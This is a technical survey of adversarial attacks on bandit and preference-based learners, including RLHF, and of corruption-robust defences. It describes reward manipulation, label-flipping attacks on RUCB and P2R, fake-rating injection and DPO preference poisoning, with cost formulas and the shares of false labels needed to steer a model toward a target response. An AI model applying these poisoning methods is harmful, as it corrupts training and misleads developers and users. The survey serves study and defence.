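The argument comes from work on ordinary bandits, where the feedback is a number. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner, Bob, and an attacker, Alice. Bob picks an option, the world generates a reward, and Alice sees both and decides how much to subtract from the reward before Bob receives it. She tries to keep the total size of her changes small.

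The attack would be easy if Alice knew each option's average reward. Suppose the target averages 0.3 and its only rival 0.8. Alice subtracts slightly more than 0.5 from the reward whenever Bob picks the rival, and changes nothing when he picks the target. The target now looks better to Bob. If his algorithm's regret grows as log T, he picks the rival only about log T times, so the total amount Alice subtracts also grows as log T. She could instead add to the target's reward, but the total change would be far larger, because once the attack worked, Bob would pick the target in nearly every round and she would have to add to the reward each time.

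In practice Alice doesn't know the averages. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rival works only if the amount exceeds the largest true gap, which she doesn't know either. Jun and colleagues have her estimate as she goes. Whenever Bob picks a rival, she subtracts just enough to bring that rival's average so far below a cautious estimate of the target's. They prove that this succeeds at logarithmic cost against two standard algorithms. One, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average and occasionally picks at random. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average and picks the highest total. Against UCB, with high probability, Bob picks each rival at most

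$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times, where σ measures the noise in the rewards and Δ₀ is a safety margin that Alice sets. If the two are equal, this comes to about 126 times in a million rounds and about 189 times in a billion.

These proofs depend on the details of the two algorithms and assume that rewards come from fixed distributions. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) removes both restrictions. It considers algorithms for adversarial bandits, which guarantee low regret for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. Assuming so little about where the losses come from does not protect these algorithms from attack, because their guarantee concerns observed regret, and the attacker only needs observed regret to be low.

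Their proof starts from an observation about equivalence. Suppose the attacker fixes in advance a replacement loss for every option in every round. The learner sees only one loss per round, for the option it picked, so it receives exactly what it would receive in a world where the replacement losses were real. Any regret bound that holds in every such world also holds in this one, with regret measured by the replacement losses. (If the replacements depended on the learner's earlier choices, the natural measure would be policy regret.)

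In the easier of the two cases they study, the target's true loss never exceeds 1 − ρ. The attacker reports a loss of 1 for every other option and leaves the target's loss unchanged. If the algorithm's regret is at most $MT^{\alpha}$, their Theorem 4.3 says that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rounds in which the learner avoids the target}] \le \frac{M T^{\alpha}}{\rho}.$$

The expected total size of the attacker's changes has the same limit, because no single change can exceed 1. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner runs.

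With T = 1,000,000, an exponent α of 1/2, M = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the observed regret is at most 10,000, and the learner chooses something other than the target in at most 20,000 rounds on average. If the target's true loss is always 0.5 and another option's is always 0, the true regret is at least 490,000. Over 100 million rounds, the learner would choose something else in at most 200,000 rounds on average, or 0.2% of the total, compared with 2% over 1 million rounds.

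Ma and Zhou remark that as the learner's regret rate improves, the attack becomes more effective and needs less total manipulation. If α were 3/4 in the example, with everything else the same, the limit on escaping rounds would rise from 20,000 to about 632,000. These numbers are guarantees, and a learner with a poor guarantee may still be easy to steer. But Ma and Zhou also prove a matching lower bound. Any attack that works against all algorithms with regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ must use total manipulation of at least that order against some of them. A lower exponent therefore reduces the manipulation such an attacker needs.

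A target whose true loss is 1 is harder to promote, because the attacker can't make any other option look worse. The attacker instead has to lower the target's reported loss in almost every round, by a small amount that shrinks over time. The total manipulation rises to order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ for a learner with square-root regret, which is still sublinear.

Ma and Zhou tested both cases on Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks options at random but favours those with low estimated losses. Each test had two options and ran for a million rounds. When the target's true loss was 0.5 and the other option's was 0, the attack raised the share of rounds in which Exp3 picked the target from 1.5% to 98.5%, and the attacker changed the losses by a total of about 14,500. When the target's true loss was 1, the attack raised that share from 0.8% to 92.4%, and the total change was about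 114,000.

They also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that tolerates a limited amount of false feedback. In the easier test, ExpRb still picked the target 98.3% of the time when its designers' formula allowed for a total change of √T, and 63.2% of the time when it allowed for $T^{0.9}$. The attacker exceeded the allowance in every run, so these results don't refute ExpRb's guarantee, but they do suggest that a modest allowance offers little protection against an attacker who can exceed it.

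Even low true regret would not rule out steering. Ma and Zhou give an example with two options whose losses are always $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$ and 1. A learner that always picks the second has a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, which is within a good algorithm's bound. If two options are equally good, promoting one of them adds no regret. Someone could therefore get a coding assistant to recommend their library over an equally good one without increasing the assistant's regret.

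### Flipping the results of duels

When feedback comes as comparisons, the attacker has no numeric reward to adjust and can only change which option won. Lyu, Yang and colleagues show in *Dueling Bandit* that this is enough to steer RUCB (relative upper confidence bound), a widely used dueling bandit algorithm. RUCB assumes that one of the K options, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time.

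RUCB keeps a table of wins. After $N_{ij}$ comparisons between options i and j, of which i has won $w_{ij}$, its optimistic estimate of how often i beats j is

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{N_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln t}{N_{ij}}},$$

where t is the round and c sets how much the algorithm explores. An option remains a candidate as long as this estimate is at least 1/2 against every rival. In each round RUCB picks a candidate and pairs it with the opponent that, by the same optimistic estimates, has the best chance of beating it. When every rival's estimate against the leading candidate has fallen below 1/2, RUCB compares the candidate with itself.

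The attacker sees each pair after RUCB has chosen it, and acts only if the pair contains the target and a rival. The attacker then draws a new result in which the target wins with some fixed probability above 1/2, and flips the real result if the two differ. The attacker doesn't need to know people's true preferences. RUCB receives results exactly as if the target were the Condorcet winner, so its own guarantee ensures that it finds the target.

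Lyu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the attacker needs only O(K ln T) flips and RUCB picks the target in all but O(K² ln T) of the T rounds. The extra factor of K in the second bound comes from duels between two non-target arms, which the attacker ignores. There are about K²/2 such pairs, and RUCB compares each pair O(ln T) times.

The constants depend on how blatant the attacker is willing to be. In the proof, the number of comparisons needed to eliminate a rival is

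$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{c\ln T} + \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac1\delta}\right)^2}{(\tilde p - \tfrac12)^2},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the target's altered win rate and δ is the allowed chance of failure for each rival. With c = 0.6, 500,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 93 comparisons if the target appears to win 95% of the time, and about 1,870 if it appears to win 60%. An attacker who wants the results to look plausible has to falsify more of them, but the number is still small beside half a million.

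Simulations with ten options agree with the theory. The attacker's target was the weakest option, which beat the best one only 5% of the time when feedback was unaltered. Lyu and colleagues measure regret by counting the positions in each pair not filled by the best option. This count stayed close to zero without an attack and rose by about 2 per round, the maximum, under attack. They also propose a defence, AA-RUCB, which allows for a known number of flips.

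Comparisons give the attacker an advantage that numerical rewards don't. Alice avoided raising the target's reward because she would have had to do it in nearly every round. In a dueling bandit, the attacker can raise the target's win rate by changing few results, because once the learner has settled on the target it compares the target with itself, which leaves no result to change.

### When shared features protect a target

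RUCB learns about each pair of responses separately. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of features, as in the proof for honest feedback, a label on one response also changes the estimates for others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, find that with numerical rewards, this makes some targets impossible to promote while keeping the total change to the rewards sublinear in the number of rounds.

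Their example has three options with two features each: the target (0, 1), and rivals (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1. If the attack worked, the learner would pick the target in almost every round, and the many unfalsified rewards it received would outweigh any sublinear amount of falsification. It would therefore correctly estimate the target's reward, and so the second weight, as 1. If its estimate of the first weight is a, the rivals' estimated rewards are 2 + a and 2 − a. At least one of these is 2 or more for any value of a, so the target can't look best.

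Without the third option, the attacker can easily succeed by altering rewards to fit the weights (−2, 1), which keep the target's reward at 1 and give its remaining rival a reward of 0. In general, a target is vulnerable if and only if some weight vector of permitted length leaves its reward unchanged and gives every other option a lower one. When each option has a separate reward, the attacker can always make such a change.

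Switching to comparisons removes the protection in this example. When the learner compares the target with itself, the features cancel and the result reveals nothing about the weights, so the learner never accumulates honest information about the target. The attacker can label every other pair as if the weights were (0, −1), which give the target a reward of −1 and both rivals −2. The regret bound of Di and colleagues for honest feedback then applies to these false weights. Each position that holds a rival adds 1 to the observed regret, so the number of rounds in which the learner picks at least one rival is at most of order d√T/κ.

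An attacker still can't reach some targets. If a response's features are a weighted average of its rivals' features, no choice of the learner's weights can rate it above all of them, but that would be a rare coincidence with ten candidate responses and 4,096 features. Honest labels on other prompts are a stronger obstacle for an attacker interested in a single topic, because they affect the same weights and may rule out the false ones that the attacker needs.

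The argument also requires the learner to stop showing the alternatives, but a policy that training keeps near a reference policy never stops completely. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and the attacker's labels imply that the target is better by 1. With a penalty strength of 1, the best policy still shows the alternative 27% of the time, and 39% of randomly drawn pairs contain both responses. The attacker would have to keep controlling the labels on those pairs, so the number of controlled labels grows linearly with T. With a penalty strength of 0.1, that number still grows linearly but is tiny, because only about one pair in 11,000 contains both responses. Bai and colleagues' measure of regret doesn't count this randomness as a loss, so a learner can have low regret by that measure even if steering it requires controlling many labels.

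### Attacking the conversion of preferences into rewards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms need numerical rewards, but people find comparisons easier to give. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use a preference-to-reward interface (P2R) to turn comparisons into rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their setting covers tasks with several steps, where the learner compares trajectories, or sequences of situations and actions. The simplest case is a single prompt and response.

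P2R first runs a random policy to obtain a baseline trajectory, τ₀. It keeps a set of reward functions consistent with people's answers so far. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R checks whether the functions in the set give nearly the same difference in reward between τ and τ₀. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the two trajectories m times. It converts the share of comparisons that τ wins into a difference in reward by inverting the link function, then discards the reward functions that fit the result badly.

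Wang, Liu and Jin prove that, with honest labels, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best one, using no more trajectories than it would need if it could see the rewards. The number of comparisons is of order $d^2/(\kappa^2 g^2)$, up to logarithms, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the error in rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. This number doesn't depend on how many trajectories the algorithm uses. P2R therefore takes up little of people's time, but a limited number of comparisons determine the learner's entire estimate of the reward.

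*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, shows how to exploit this. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites it as its example of an attack on online RLHF.

 The attacker intercepts each comparison and wants the learner to adopt a target policy that always takes one particular action in each situation. The false labels follow an altered reward:

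$$r^{\dagger}(\tau) = \begin{cases} r^*(\tau) & \text{if the target policy could produce } \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Rewards in this setting are never negative, so the lowest possible reward is 0. The attacker leaves a comparison unchanged if the target policy could produce τ. Otherwise, the attacker replaces the label with a random one in which τ beats the baseline with probability $\sigma(-r^*(\tau_0))$, as if its reward were 0. P2R then learns the altered reward, under which the target policy is optimal.

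The attack assumes that the altered reward belongs to the class of reward functions that P2R considers, since P2R may otherwise be unable to represent it. It also assumes that the baseline either is a trajectory that the target policy could produce or has a true reward of exactly 0. Otherwise the altered reward would change the baseline's value, and the labels would imply that the baseline differs from itself. P2R gets its baseline from a random policy, so an attacker can't be sure that it will meet this condition. The attacker also has to know the baseline's true reward to draw the false labels correctly.

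Yang, Lyu and colleagues bound the number of false labels by a quantity of order $d^2/(\epsilon^2\kappa^2)$, again up to logarithms. This result is weaker than the one for RUCB because the proof only limits the number of comparisons that P2R requests, so the bound would hold even if the attacker falsified every one. The attack needs few false labels relative to the length of training, but the theorem doesn't show that they are a small share of the labels P2R requests.

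Their claim that the learner's policy differs from the target policy by at most ε/H, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory, also needs an extra condition. If everything the target policy could do had a true reward of 0, the altered reward would be 0 everywhere and the learner would have no reason to prefer the target. The attack only lowers the reward of the alternatives, so it works best when the target's true reward is fairly high.

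One test of the attack used a simulated 11 × 11 grid. An agent starts in the centre and takes five steps, at each one moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. Moving right has the highest reward, 0.8, and moving down the lowest, 0.2. With honest comparisons, the agent learned to move right. Under attack, it learned to move down, and the number of attacked trajectories grew sublinearly.

The false labels in this test need not look extreme. The baseline was a move down from the centre, which satisfies the baseline assumption. Honest judges would prefer moving right to this baseline 65% of the time, and the attacker reduces that to 45%. Moving down ties with the baseline at 50%, so a difference of five percentage points is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour, provided that P2R measures it accurately. By the formula for m at the paper's settings, leaving out its constant, that takes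 about 28 billion comparisons for each new action in each square. Only a simulator could supply that many, so the experiment confirms the mechanism without showing how much an attack on a real system would require. The paper also proposes a defence, R-P2R, for attackers who can falsify only a limited number of labels per trajectory.

### Low regret without the right parameters

A learner can have low regret and still infer the wrong reward, even when nobody lies. In *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021) study a learner that tries to infer what someone values by watching their choices. The person always makes the best available choice, and the learner sees it without error. Under these conditions, the learner's regret grows only as √T, and the average error its predictions make in the value of the person's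 choices goes to zero. But Chen and Kılınç-Karzan warn that none of their regret guarantees ensures that the estimated parameters are close to the true ones.

Suppose a shopper values two products at 0.9 and 0.1 and chooses one of them each day. A learner that estimates the values at 0.6 and 0.4 predicts every choice correctly, so it has no regret and no reason to change its estimate. The mistake matters only when the offer changes, for example to one unit of the first product or three of the second. The shopper would still take the first, valuing it at 0.9 against 0.3, but the learner would predict the second, because its estimates are 0.6 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

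Accurate predictions of users' labels are weak evidence that a model has learned what users want. The predictions can be just as accurate under a steering attack, because the attacker's labels are consistent with a reward that the learner has found. To detect the attack, a developer would need comparisons that the learner has stopped making, labeled by people the attacker doesn't control.

### What the attacker has to intercept

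The attacks on Bob, Exp3, RUCB and P2R all require the attacker to see every piece of feedback and change it before it reaches the learner. Jun and colleagues suggest that in a large system this could happen when software matches each reward to the choice that earned it, or when it sends the matched records to the component that updates the policy. An employee or intruder with access to those records could do it, but an ordinary user could not.

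Users can add labels of their own. If the better of two responses leads by 1 in true reward, honest judges prefer it 73% of the time. Accounts that always vote for the worse response must supply about 32% of the labels on that comparison to give the worse response a majority. If the lead is only 0.2, they need about 9%. These are large shares of the feedback on a popular question, but the accounts may need them only while the learner is still comparing the two responses.

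*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker of this kind for numerical rewards. The attacker can't alter genuine feedback but can add fake ratings within the normal range, as someone with fake accounts might on a restaurant site. Against UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has tried a rival option a certain number of times, then adds enough fake ratings at the bottom of the range to pull that option's average below a cautious estimate of the target's.

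Suppose a rival has an average of 0.8 after 346 genuine ratings, the estimate for the target is 0.3, and the lowest possible rating is 0. About 577 fake ratings of 0 would pull the rival's average below the target's estimate. UCB's uncertainty bonus shrinks as ratings accumulate, including fake ones, so UCB then doesn't choose the rival for a time that grows exponentially with the number of ratings. During that time the learner collects no genuine ratings of the rival that would correct its average.

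Zeng and colleagues tested this attack with ten films from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and made the least popular film the target. Under attack, UCB picked the target in 99.68% of a million rounds. When they added the same fake ratings at random times, it picked the target only 0.02% of the time. The attack therefore depends heavily on watching the learner and acting at the right moment. A second version, which adds fake ratings in small batches with pauses between them, also reached 99.68%.

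This attacker can still rate any option at any time, whether or not the learner has shown it, which users of a chatbot or coding tool usually cannot do. The learner in these experiments also accepts every rating. Zeng and colleagues note that a steady supply of honest ratings for the rivals could dilute the fake ones and make the cost of the attack grow linearly.

Training on a fixed dataset provides that kind of dilution, because the honest comparisons stay in the data whatever the model comes to prefer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses label flips in DPO for a simple class of policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. Flipping a label shifts the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current state. To install a target policy, the attacker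 has to find existing pairs whose shifts add up to the total required. This is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no such set of pairs exists.

They also prove that the attacker must flip at least $\|g^{\dagger}\|/(2\beta)$ labels, where $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the honest loss at the target policy. That loss is a sum over all the pairs, so a dataset ten times as large, with the same mix of comparisons, typically requires about ten times as many flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* also cites a proof that misleading offline training may take a large poisoned set when the attacker adds pairs instead of flipping labels. An online learner that has settled on the target gathers very few new comparisons between the target and its rivals, so the attacker has much less honest evidence to outweigh.

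## Regret bounds that tolerate a limited number of false labels

The attacks on UCB and RUCB succeed with few false labels partly because those algorithms assume that every label is true. A learner designed to tolerate some false labels can keep its true regret low as long as their number stays below a limit its designer has assumed, called the corruption budget, C. The regret that such a learner can guarantee grows in proportion to C.

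Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the budget for numerical rewards. They were motivated by problems such as click fraud and fake reviews, where most feedback follows a stable pattern and a small part does not. Their attacker may change the reward of any option in any round. The corruption in a round is the largest of these changes, and C caps the total over all rounds. When the feedback is a single bit, every change has size 1, so C is the largest number of labels the attacker can flip.

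### Why fast learners are fragile

Lykouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with active arm elimination, an algorithm that tries the options in turn, keeps an average reward and a confidence interval for each, and drops an option once its interval lies entirely below another's. Over T rounds, it needs about log(T)/Δ² tries to drop an option whose average reward is Δ below the best. That is about 55 tries when Δ is 0.5 and T is one million. Dropping worse options this quickly keeps regret low, but it also makes the outcome depend on a short early phase. An attacker who corrupts a few dozen early rewards can get the best option dropped, and the algorithm never tries it again.

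A simple repair is to widen the intervals. After n tries, a total corruption of C can shift an option's average by at most C/n, so the learner extends each interval on either side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{C}{n},$$

where K is the number of options and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The best option then survives with high probability. For each worse option, the regret is of order (log(KT/δ) + C)/Δ. The drawback is that the learner pays for C false rewards even if nobody attacks.

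Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running a fast copy of the algorithm alongside a slow one. The learner uses the slow copy in a random 1/C of the rounds, so out of C units of corruption the slow copy receives about one on average. Whenever the slow copy drops an option, the fast copy drops it too. The full version runs about log T copies, each used half as often as the one before. One of them suits the actual value of C, so nobody has to know C in advance.

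The random choice protects the slow copy because this attacker must commit to a change before learning which option the learner has drawn. An attacker who saw the option first could often work out which copy chose it. For example, if the learner tries an option that the fast copy has already dropped, the choice probably came from the slow copy, and the attacker can use false rewards only in those rounds. The label-flipping attacker in the dueling bandit sees each pair before deciding whether to act, so defences for that setting need a different method.

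### The least that C false labels can cost

No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. Lykouris and colleagues give an example with two options whose rewards differ by 1. The attacker makes the options look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess and loses C/2 on average. Any fixed share of false feedback can therefore cause linear regret. If the attacker corrupts the first 1% of T rounds, the expected loss is at least 0.5% of T.

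The damage from false labels grows with the number of options the learner must tell apart. Di and colleagues prove this with d separate actions, one with a reward of 1/4 and the rest with 0. Whenever the learner compares the best action with another, the attacker replaces the result with a coin toss, stopping after C replacements. Comparisons between two of the other actions are coin tosses anyway. Until the attacker stops, every label is therefore random, and the learner's choices cannot depend on which action is best.

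Suppose there are 100 actions and C is 1,000. In the first 25,000 rounds the learner fills 50,000 positions, so at most 50 of the actions can have appeared in 1,000 or more comparisons. If the best action is one of the other 50, the learner still has no information about it. At least 24,000 of the rounds compared two worse actions, and each added 1/2 to the loss, for a total of at least 12,000. In general the loss is of order dC, because the attacker needs false labels only when the best action appears, while the learner has to test every action enough times that the false labels would run out.

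### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Di and colleagues match this lower bound, up to logarithms, with an algorithm called RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandit). It follows the steps of the honest-feedback proof, but gives each past label a weight when estimating the reward:

$$\lambda\,\theta_t = \sum_{i<t} w_i\,\big(o_i - \sigma(\theta_t \cdot z_i)\big)\, z_i, \qquad w_i = \min\Big(1, \frac{\alpha}{u_i}\Big).$$

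Here $u_i$ is the learner's uncertainty about the pair at the time it showed the pair, and α is a threshold that the designer sets. The matrix that tracks uncertainty also counts each comparison by its weight. A label on a familiar kind of comparison gets full weight, and a label on an unfamiliar one gets less. The weight depends only on the pair, so a false label and an honest one on the same comparison count equally, and RCDB does not try to identify which labels are false.

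The label weights limit the effect of any one label. Flipping label i changes $o_i$ by 1, which shifts the right-hand side by $w_i z_i$. The length of this shift, measured relative to the data already collected, is at most $w_i u_i$, which the label weights keep at or below α. C flips can therefore together add at most αC to the radius of the ellipsoid that contains the true weights. Di and colleagues set $\alpha = \sqrt{d}/(C\sqrt{\kappa})$, which makes αC equal to $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, about the same as the allowance for ordinary noise, so the radius hardly depends on C. If the learner instead gave every label full weight and enlarged the ellipsoid to cover C worst-case flips, the same proof would give a regret term of order C√T.

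The false labels still have a cost, which comes from the rounds with reduced weight. In those rounds $w_t = \alpha/u_t$, so the uncertainty $u_t$ equals $w_t u_t^2/\alpha$. The elliptical potential argument limits the sum of $w_t u_t^2$ to order d/κ, so the uncertainties in these rounds add up to at most order d/(ακ). Multiplying by the radius gives dC/κ. The rounds with full weight contribute the same amount as in the honest case, and the total is

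$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\left(\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa} + \frac{dC}{\kappa}\right).$$

The two terms are equal when C = √T, so 1,000 false labels over a million rounds at most double the bound for honest feedback.

If nobody is lying, a learner that allows for false labels needlessly discounts good ones. Suppose, in one dimension, that every comparison has a feature difference of 1, κ = λ = 1, and the designer allows for ten false labels. The first label then has a weight of 0.1, and the weights reach 1 only after about 180 comparisons.

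The regret bound for Di and colleagues' second algorithm, which is for the sigmoid, gains the term dBC/κ when there are false labels, where B is the limit on the size of the reward weights. The factor 1/κ remains because the attacker can wait for a comparison where the link function is nearly flat. For example, if the true reward gap is 10 and the attacker makes the worse response win once in 100 comparisons, the gap appears to be only 4.6. The corruption term is also B times as large as RCDB's, so this algorithm improves learning from honest labels but not the defence against false ones.

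Di and colleagues tested RCDB in simulations with 32 actions, five features and 2,000 rounds, and an attacker could falsify the labels in 45 of those rounds. They tried four attacks: flipping the first 45 labels, flipping labels at random, making one chosen bad action win every comparison, and flipping only labels that agreed with the true preference. The last was especially damaging because honest judges sometimes prefer the worse action, and the attacker left those labels alone, so at the start the learner saw only wrong labels. RCDB had lower regret than three algorithms without the weights, even though Di and colleagues tuned those algorithms to each attack, but RCDB had the advantage of knowing C. Its regret rose roughly linearly as they increased C from 20 to 200, as the bound predicts.

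### Choosing a tolerance without knowing C

A developer rarely knows how many labels are false, so they have to choose a tolerance, $\bar C$. If the true number is at or below it, Di and colleagues' bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of C, so the guarantee is no stronger when fewer labels are false than the developer allowed for. If the true number is higher, the only guarantee left is that regret grows no faster than T.

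Setting $\bar C$ to √T leaves the growth rate for honest feedback unchanged. Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and others that this is about the best possible against an attacker who sees the learner's choices, because an algorithm that is nearly optimal without an attack cannot keep its regret sublinear once the false labels exceed the order of √T. For a million labels, √T is 1,000 (0.1%), and for 100 million it is 10,000 (0.01%). The tolerable share of false labels therefore shrinks as the product becomes more popular, while the share supplied by an attacker who runs a fixed fraction of the accounts stays the same.

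The steering argument for low-regret learners also applies to RCDB. Suppose an attacker can rewrite labels to follow a false reward in which the target leads every rival by 1, and some choice of weights fits that reward. The learner cannot tell these labels from honest ones, so its regret by the false reward is at most of order $d(\sqrt{T} + \bar C)/\kappa$, and it shows a rival in at most about that many rounds. With 100 features and $\bar C = \sqrt{T}$, and ignoring $\kappa$, this is 200,000 rounds in a million (20%) and 2 million in 100 million (2%). Raising the tolerance $\bar C$ forces the attacker to rewrite more labels, but it also slows down learning from honest users. No setting of $\bar C$ both forces the attacker to rewrite a fixed share of the labels and guarantees sublinear regret.

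### When the bound says nothing

Losing one unit of reward in every round gives a regret of T, so a bound larger than T is of little use. Ignoring κ, constants and logarithms, RCDB's corruption term reaches T when dC = T. With d = 100 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this happens at C = 10,000 false labels, or 1%. The critical share is 1/d for any number of rounds. It was a fifth of the labels in Di and colleagues' simulations, which had five features, and it is one label in 4,096 with the 4,096-feature hidden state that Bai and colleagues used. Including κ for a largest reward gap of 4 lowers that last share to about one in 230,000. A developer would probably collect more wrong labels than that by accident, for example from misplaced clicks.

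Some work on imperfect human feedback assumes that people's judgments improve with experience, so the corruption fades instead of remaining a fixed share of the labels. If the corruption in round t shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total is only about 2√T, or 2,000 over a million rounds, and a bound like RCDB's keeps its square-root rate. The result depends heavily on how fast the corruption fades. If it shrinks as $t^{-0.1}$, the total over a million rounds is about 280,000. The regret is still sublinear in theory, but with 100 features the bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10²⁰ rounds.

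It is reasonable to assume that false labels become rarer over time when they come from users who are getting used to a product. But an attacker has no reason to become more honest, and can also wait until the learner has reduced its protections against false labels.

### When false labels outvote honest ones

For a single comparison, the limit is different. The 9% and 32% given earlier for accounts that always vote for the worse response are two cases of a general formula. Suppose honest users prefer a safe response to an unsafe one with probability p, and a share h of the labels comes from hostile users who always choose the unsafe one. The safe response then wins p(1 − h) of the time. It loses its majority when

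$$h > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

An attacker who can see and flip labels needs fewer false labels, because they can flip only the ones that favour the safe response. Changing a share of p − 1/2 of all labels then reverses the majority.

| Honest users who prefer the safe response | Reward gap | Hostile share that produces a tie | Flipped share that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 9% | 5% |
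| 73% | 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 44% | 40% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 49.5% | 49% |

Beyond these shares, no algorithm can recover the honest majority's preference from the labels alone, because honest people who preferred the unsafe response would produce labels with the same frequencies. The developer needs other information, such as which source each label came from.

A hostile minority below the threshold can still do harm. If honest users prefer the safe response 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from hostile users who always choose the unsafe one, the safe response wins 63% of comparisons and its lead in estimated reward falls from 2.2 to 0.5. Suppose the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and the penalty strength is 1. Preference training would then rank the responses correctly but still give the unsafe one a probability of 37%, compared with 10% if everyone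 were honest.

These thresholds look far more forgiving than the 1% at which RCDB's bound stops being useful, because a regret bound must hold even against attackers who concentrate their false labels where they matter most. In Di and colleagues' construction with 100 actions, the best action appears in only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs, so an attacker could control every comparison involving it by altering about 2% of the feedback.

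### Defences for RUCB and P2R

Lyu and colleagues defend RUCB by changing a single line of it. Their version, AA-RUCB (attack-aware RUCB), takes an assumed limit A on the number of flips and raises every optimistic win rate by a margin that grows with A. The best option then stays a candidate even if the attacker has made it lose some comparisons. With A = 0 the algorithm is the same as RUCB. Otherwise Lyu and colleagues give a regret of

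$$O\big(K^2 \ln T + A\sqrt{\ln T}\big).$$

For ten options, 500,000 rounds and 1,000 flipped labels, the two terms of the regret bound are about 1,300 and 3,600, ignoring constants. Under a successful attack on plain RUCB, the same measure of regret approaches a million. The researchers consider some limit on the attacker necessary, since without one no learner could distinguish manipulation from ordinary noise.

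The regret caused by false labels must depend on K, although the second term suggests that it doesn't. The problem with d separate actions in Di and colleagues' lower bound is also a dueling bandit with a Condorcet winner, and its attacker has the same powers as the one AA-RUCB is meant to resist. Every algorithm must therefore incur regret of order KA on some problem of this kind, so the notation must hide a factor that grows with K. This factor makes little difference with ten options, but it would matter to a learner choosing among thousands of candidate responses.

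Yang and colleagues propose R-P2R, a defence for learners that convert comparisons into rewards. It assumes a limit on the number of false labels per trajectory instead of over the whole run. If an attacker can flip b of the m labels from which P2R infers a trajectory's reward, the share of wins changes by at most b/m and the inferred reward by at most b/(κm). R-P2R raises its reward estimates by an amount that reflects the attacker's assumed power, so the learner keeps exploring trajectories that the attacker has made look worse. If the assumed power is zero, R-P2R is identical to P2R.

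The method depends on asking the same question many times. For P2R, m is of order

$$\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\epsilon_0^2\,\kappa^2},$$

where d is the eluder dimension and ε₀ is half the error in rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. Take a dimension of 100, a 5% chance of failure, a tolerable error of 0.1 and a largest reward gap of 4. Leaving out the constant, the formula then requires nearly a billion comparisons for one trajectory. To keep the inferred reward within ε₀ of the truth by the bound b/(κm), the attacker must control no more than about 0.09% of them. A chatbot or coding assistant usually gets at most one reaction to a given response, so P2R's guarantee doesn't describe such a system, and a per-trajectory budget for false labels would mean little there.

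### False labels when honest ones arrive late

RCDB updates its estimate after every label, but a deployed model usually learns from labels only after a delay. Cursor's users, for example, react between updates to a model that has not yet been trained on their latest feedback. Delay makes false labels more dangerous because the learner has fewer labels and each one has more influence.

Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, combines the two problems. The attacker can flip up to C labels, and the labels arrive after delays that are either random or chosen by an adversary. A straightforward analysis leads to a regret term that multiplies the corruption by the delay. Oh avoids it by noting that the learner knows which pair it has shown even while it waits for the result. The algorithm, RCDP-UCB, measures uncertainty using every pair shown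 so far, including those still waiting for labels, and fixes each weight when it chooses the pair. An attacker who manipulates the arrival times cannot change the weights. The errors from corruption and delay then add up instead of multiplying, and with κ left out the regret is of order

$$d\big(\sqrt{T} + C + D\big).$$

For random delays, D is the average delay in rounds. For adversarial delays, it is the square root of the sum of the delays. Oh also proves a lower bound that matches this upper bound for random delays. For adversarial delays, the lower bound's delay term is smaller by a factor of √d.

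D can be much larger for adversarial delays than for random ones. If every label arrives 10,000 rounds late over a million rounds, D is 10,000 by the formula for random delays. The delays add up to 10¹⁰, so D is 100,000 by the adversarial formula. With 100 features, even the smaller figure makes the delay term equal to T. The bound may therefore be useless for a busy service that retrains every few hours, even if no labels are false.

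The algorithm also allows for information that becomes available only after the choice. Oh's examples include the temperature of a delivered meal, and for a coding assistant it might be whether the code passes its tests. The learner predicts this information from what it can see before choosing. The basic regret bound requires the prediction error to shrink as quickly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and slower learning adds to the regret.

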